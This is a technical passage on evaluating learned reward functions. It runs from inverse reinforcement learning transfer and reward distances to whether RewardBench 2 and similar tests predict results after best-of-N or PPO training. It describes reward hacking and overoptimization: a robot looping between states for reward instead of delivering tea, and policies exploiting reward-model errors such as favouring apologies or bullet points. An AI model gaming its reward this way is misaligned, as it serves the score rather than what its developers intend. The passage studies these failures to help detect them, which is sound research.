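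In the tea robot's original building, for example, we can write the shaped reward as 2 for waiting in the kitchen, 29 for moving on from there, −1 for waiting in the hall and 0 for moving on to the study. Suppose the new building has a sloping floor, and a robot that waits in the hall rolls back into the kitchen. Proper shaping would give −28 for that transition, but this reward still gives −1. The robot can then alternate between rewards of 29 and −1 forever, for a return of about 148, compared with a return of 29 for delivering the tea.

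In the original building, the STARC distance between this reward and the true one is 0. The EPIC distance over the four possible moves is 0.64 if rooms and actions are equally likely in the averages. The nonzero EPIC distance is a useful warning here, although it would be the same if the floor never changed.

A new discount factor can cause a similar failure. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the training data cannot distinguish a reward from shaped versions of it, the learned reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a different γ. With the shaped tea reward, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the return from waiting in the kitchen forever from 20 to 40. Direct delivery returns only 29 at the new γ, so the best policy never delivers the tea. EPIC, DARD and STARC all use a fixed γ, so none accounts for this change.

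Changing only the starting states is much safer. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this kind of transfer trivial to guarantee, in an idealized setting where the data determine the expert's policy in every state.

### Learning from more than one environment

Demonstrations from a second environment can remove some of the ambiguity. If the tea robot's developers knew that an attempt was worth 8 on average with an 80% door and 5 with a 50% door, only rewards of 10 and 0 would fit both. (Demonstrations don't reveal such averages directly, but they do constrain them.)

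In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give conditions under which a learned reward transfers to new dynamics. They measure the difference between two sets of dynamics by the angles between certain spaces associated with them. Two experts who share a reward but act under sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to recover a reward that transfers to any dynamics. One expert can be enough if the dynamics change only slightly. These results presumably depend on a restricted class of rewards, since two averages cannot determine the separate values of three outcomes for an action with three possible outcomes.

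*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes algorithms for deciding where to collect demonstrations when they are expensive and only certain environments are available. The algorithms choose which dynamics to query the expert in, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need. This gives testers an alternative to choosing between EPIC and DARD. If the training data already come from several buildings, fewer of the transitions in the next building will be unfamiliar.

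### When the transition model is wrong

DARD can also go wrong when the environment stays the same but the transition model is inaccurate. Shaping still cancels, but Wulfe and colleagues describe how DARD can overestimate or underestimate the distance between rewards that differ in other ways.

The model may predict impossible transitions on which the rewards disagree, making harmless differences look serious. This would happen in the five-cell row if the model predicted a door that didn't exist. Reward A's distance would still be 0.51, but it would be a false alarm.

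The model may instead fail to predict possible transitions on which the rewards disagree, which hides real differences. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model learned from data with very few collisions. If the model never predicts a collision, two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions may look equivalent. DARD would still detect the difference if the coverage distribution contained collisions, because it also evaluates each reward directly on the covered transitions. But if the data contain too few collisions to train the model, they may also contain too few to reveal the difference.

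This second kind of error is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to investigate when the distance is low. It is also likely to affect the events that matter most, such as crashes and falls, because these are rare in data from competent drivers and robots.

### DARD with a learned transition model

Wulfe and colleagues repeated their Bouncing Balls and Reacher experiments using neural networks trained on transitions from random actions as the transition models. They call this version DARD-L. The table compares the distances computed with these networks to those computed with the known models, for the two learned rewards that a developer might have to choose between.

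| Task and coverage | Regress, known model | Regress, learned model | Pref, known model | Pref, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, random | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| Bouncing Balls, expert | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| Reacher, random | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Reacher, expert | 0.184 | 0.143 | 0.251 | 0.210 |

In the first three rows, the learned model makes almost no difference. Wulfe and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of variables in each task and partly to DARD's use of single-step predictions, which keeps errors from building up over a long simulated run. The rewards were also mostly insensitive to small errors in the predicted states.

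The exception is Reacher under expert coverage, where the learned model lowered Regress's distance by 22% and Pref's by 16%, making both rewards look more accurate than they were. An expert keeps the tip of the arm close to the target. There, the reward depends mainly on whether the tip is near enough to earn the bonus, so a tiny error in the predicted position can add or remove the whole bonus.

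Wulfe and colleagues examined the 200 transitions where the transformed rewards differed most between the two models. The learned model consistently placed the tip too far from the target, often clearly outside the bonus zone. They attribute this to the squared-error training loss, which gives very small distances hardly any weight. Rewards are easier to predict outside the zone than at its edge, so DARD-L tested the learned rewards on easier cases. Training on random actions may also have contributed to the model's error, since they seldom keep the arm near the target.

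The errors did not change the ranking. Both distances fell by the same amount, so Pref's distance exceeds Regress's by 0.067 with either model. The distances might not fall equally for two rewards that differed mainly at the edge of the bonus zone.

The experiments provide less evidence about false alarms. The Feasibility reward, which returns noise on impossible transitions, should be the most vulnerable to a model that predicts slightly impossible states, but its DARD-L distance was 0 in both tasks. This is probably because the rule for deciding what counted as possible allowed some margin, since a neural network's predictions are almost never exact.

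## Do test scores of language-model rewards predict the policies trained on them?

Most of the evidence so far comes from mazes, robot arms and other simulated control tasks. When a language model writes a response, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token appended. A model can append any token to any text, so the impossible transitions that EPIC and DARD treat differently hardly arise. A reward model usually gives one score to the whole response, which is why the earlier examples could treat a response as a single action. The remaining difficulty is that a policy may receive prompts or write responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

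Shaping also causes little trouble, because it adds the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt and so cancels when a tester compares two of them. Testers therefore skip canonicalization and measure accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the better response higher. The prompts and responses in the test serve as the coverage distribution.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

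*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, with 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, so they are unlikely to overlap with the tasks used to evaluate trained policies. Twenty language models wrote most of the responses, and people wrote a few.

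In five of the domains, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt and passes if the one correct response gets the highest score. Random scoring would pass 25% of the time. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

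Malik and colleagues compared these scores with results in two uses of a reward model. In one, best-of-N selection, a fixed language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They tested 113 reward models with N = 16 on seven evaluations, including math, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result was 0.87. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example responses but not yet on preferences. Stronger models got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of reward model mattered less, so the 0.87 correlation may not hold for them.

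The other use was PPO training of the same Tulu model with 17 reward models. The PPO column below gives the trained policy's average score on nine tasks. Before PPO, the model scores 54.1, and a version trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, scores 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
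| Same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three Llama-based reward models score highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but they barely improve the policy in PPO. Among these three, the order reverses in PPO. The model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, is also the best in best-of-16, but its PPO policy reaches only 54.5.

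The two reward models in the last row were trained only on the Skywork dataset, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. Only the Llama-based mismatched models are strong in best-of-N, although Malik and colleagues describe all five that way. The two Skywork models do worse in best-of-N than all but one of the nine matched models, so of their two test scores, only the benchmark score is misleading.

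Among the nine matched models, benchmark scores vary by 19 points, but the results of the policies trained with PPO stay within 1.2 points of each other. Based on the published scores, the correlation between benchmark and PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three trained on reversed preferences. The benchmark can therefore identify a broken reward model, but among reasonable ones it tended to give higher scores to those that led to worse policies, because the Llama-based models scored highest on it.

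These PPO results come from the best checkpoints across several training settings, so they may hide a decline later in training. The gap for the mismatched models persisted when Malik and colleagues changed the KL penalty. Other accuracy benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, also failed to predict this gap.

Unfamiliar prompts are a plausible cause of the Skywork models' weaker PPO results. The cause is less clear for the Llama-based models, because two had learned from both datasets and one from the matching data alone, and their base model, like Tulu, descends from Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor responses written by their own base model, which might push a Tulu policy in an unhelpful direction, but their experiments don't establish that this explains the weaker results. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward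 model and applying it to one's own base model and prompts, rather than using the finished reward model.

### Why selection and training can favor different reward models

Best-of-N selection chooses among N responses sampled from the original model. If the model gives a response with probability p, the chance that it appears among 16 samples is at most 16p, so selection cannot make any response more than 16 times as likely. The coverage factor C in Tang and colleagues' bound is therefore at most √16 = 4, and the average learned and true rewards of the selected responses can differ by at most four times the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses. In the earlier example of an overrated answer with a probability of 0.001, best-of-16 would choose that answer 1.6% of the time, whereas a policy fully optimized at β = 1 would give it 52% of the time.

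PPO has no such limit. Malik and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.05. At the theoretical optimum, if two responses start out equally likely and one scores one point higher, the higher-scoring response becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as the other. Real training stops long before this, but it can still make some kinds of response common that would almost never appear in 16 samples from the starting model.

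*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes a similar reversal. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, are often better at choosing among candidate answers than outcome reward models, which score the whole solution. In reinforcement learning their advantage is less clear, and outcome rewards can do better, because the step scores are noisier and policies learn to exploit them.

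### How far training can go before the true reward falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as optimization continues. They used one reward model as the true reward, had it label training data for others, and then optimized policies against those others. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in true reward with

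R = d(a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain is greatest when ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when ln d = a/b. So whatever the constants, the formula implies that the policy has lost its entire gain by the time the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

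Per unit of KL divergence, reinforcement learning with PPO improved and overoptimized more slowly than best-of-N. This suggests that PPO is riskier because it can move the policy much farther, not because each unit of divergence does more damage. In these experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably increase the true reward at a given divergence, so any benefit from the penalty would have to come from keeping the policy closer to its starting point, which early stopping also does.

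Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the true reward. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each response has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain cannot exceed

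σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

If M is 300,000 and p is one in a thousand, the logarithm is 6.4, so the gain is at most 3.6σ, and allowing a KL divergence above 6.4 does not raise that limit. Ten times as much data would raise it by only 17%, to 4.2σ. The theorem limits the gain but does not predict the later fall. It also means that a KL budget that is safe for one reward model may be too large for one trained on less data.

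Aouad and colleagues tested this relationship with up to 300,000 comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as the learned rewards. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. But they used best-of-N and tilted policies, so the close fit doesn't establish that PPO follows the same curve.

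How quickly a policy starts producing responses that the reward model misjudges also matters. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses have a negligible effect on policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, over any fixed training time. This is consistent with the tilting example, in which an answer with a probability of 0.001 took over half of the policy's output, because that example describes the final optimum and their result describes the path toward it.

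The difference arises because each policy-gradient update changes a response's score inside the policy in proportion to the response's current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. If every response has its own adjustable parameter and there is no KL penalty, the probability p of an overrated response at first grows at a rate of about Δp², where Δ is the size of the error. The response therefore takes roughly 1/(Δp) units of time to become common. With Δ = 7, that is about 143 units for a one-in-a-thousand response and 143,000 for a one-in-a-million response. But the reward gap needed at the final optimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Short training runs may therefore end before the policy reaches some of the errors that the tilting formula predicts.

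However, a neural network uses the same parameters to produce all its responses, so if a reward model wrongly favors a whole category of responses, the policy can quickly learn to produce them, even if each one is rare. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Apologies as a group are not improbable, even though any particular one may be.

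Nearly all earlier research on overoptimization relies on synthetic rewards, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a policy throughout training. The general rise and fall matches theory, but the turning point could be quite different with human judgments, which may be less consistent than a reward model's scores.

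### Accurate rewards that differ too little

A policy can also improve slowly under a reward model that makes no ranking errors. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to low reward variance, which means the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. This problem does not involve extrapolation, so more accurate scores on unfamiliar responses would not necessarily fix it.

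Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. If their rewards are 1 and 0, each reward is 0.5 away from the average. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, each is only 0.01 away, and the training signal is 50 times weaker. The reward model's accuracy is the same in both cases, and best-of-N selection makes the same choice because it depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying all the rewards by 50 would restore the signal here. But it would not help a reward model whose only large reward differences involve responses the policy hardly ever gives, since those differences would grow as well.

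Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance at the start of training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times as large. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one, if the inaccurate one scores a good response much higher than others and the policy already produces that response reasonably often. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

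To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. Some preference pairs were on-policy, meaning the initial policy wrote the responses, and the rest came from an existing dataset called UltraFeedback. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They also made a flattened copy of the true reward, which ranks all responses in the same order but with smaller differences between their scores. They put all the rewards on the same scale before training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on each.

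| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Rank by gain in true reward after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
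| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | – |

The ranks in the last column follow from the published rank correlations, which are consistent with only one ordering of the six rewards. An epoch is one pass through the training prompts.

Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. The true reward had a lower variance than any of the five trained reward models, and in the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward could be more effective than training on the true one. This advantage is temporary because, with longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under a learned reward and may fall.

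The best reward model also depends on the initial policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four publicly available reward models, and no reward model produced the largest gain for every language model. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance with every initial policy, and training on it produced the largest increase in its own score. But because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest gain in true reward. A benchmark that gives each reward model the same score regardless of the policy cannot reflect these differences.

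Low variance in reward scores might also explain the poor results of the Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments. Testing this would require measuring the variance of those models' scores on the Tulu policy's responses.

### Testing on the policy's own responses

Razin and colleagues also report accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar responses. Across all six rewards, the correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward was −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. But the flattened reward, which was designed to be accurate but slow to train the policy, strongly affects both correlations. Among the five trained reward models, the table gives a rank correlation with the gain of 0.6 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.3 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. The model with the highest UltraFeedback accuracy of the five, 76.2%, produced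 the smallest gain.

This supports testing on the policy's responses, but the experiment used only five reward models, and they rank in the same order by on-policy accuracy as by reward variance. The experiment therefore can't show which property mattered. The results were nearly the same on training prompts and on held-out prompts from the same dataset, so new prompts of a familiar kind were not a problem in these short training runs.

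Shang and colleagues found that the choice of prompts had a larger effect. A reward model's accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy predicted the policy's performance much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did.

Shang and colleagues also argue that accuracy counts every mistake equally, even on suitable prompts. Suppose a policy often gives a mediocre response and rarely gives the best one. With correct rewards, training may first move the policy toward the mediocre response and leave it there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score can avoid this delay, although an accuracy test counts that score as an error. They therefore designed versions of accuracy that account for how much each mistake harms training. Across several datasets and three families of language model, these versions usually correlated more strongly with the trained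 policy's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing between two responses. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE-Preference. Lai and colleagues then trained a copy of the same language model with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on other tasks the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

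Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to correct choices made for bad reasons. For example, a reward model may prefer a comforting reply to a clinical one because the comforting reply has bullet points. The test counts this choice as correct, but a policy trained on the reward model may learn to add bullet points instead of comfort. Lai and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write reference explanations and check the reward models' explanations against them. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had explanations that failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

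They then calculated how well two scores predicted the trained policies' average performance. One was ordinary accuracy, and the other counted a choice as correct only if the explanation was also right. The published correlations appear to cover seven reward models, since adding RRM-32B to the six with published policy scores reproduces them. The table also gives the correlations for those six alone.

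| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Checked explanations, all seven | Checked explanations, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Ordinary accuracy was a fairly good predictor for the other six reward models, so its low published correlations are mostly due to RRM-32B. Failing to detect RRM-32B is still a serious weakness, because developers need a test mainly to find reward models that ruin a policy. Checking explanations did detect it. However, Lai and colleagues had trained two of the seven reward models to give explanations that match the references, and all except RRM-32B are Qwen3 models or were trained from them. The correlations above 0.9 may therefore be lower for a more varied set.

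Newer benchmarks may predict training results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Malik and colleagues' results suggest that such a claim should be checked with reward models built from several base models, because testing only matched models would have missed the largest failures in their PPO experiments.
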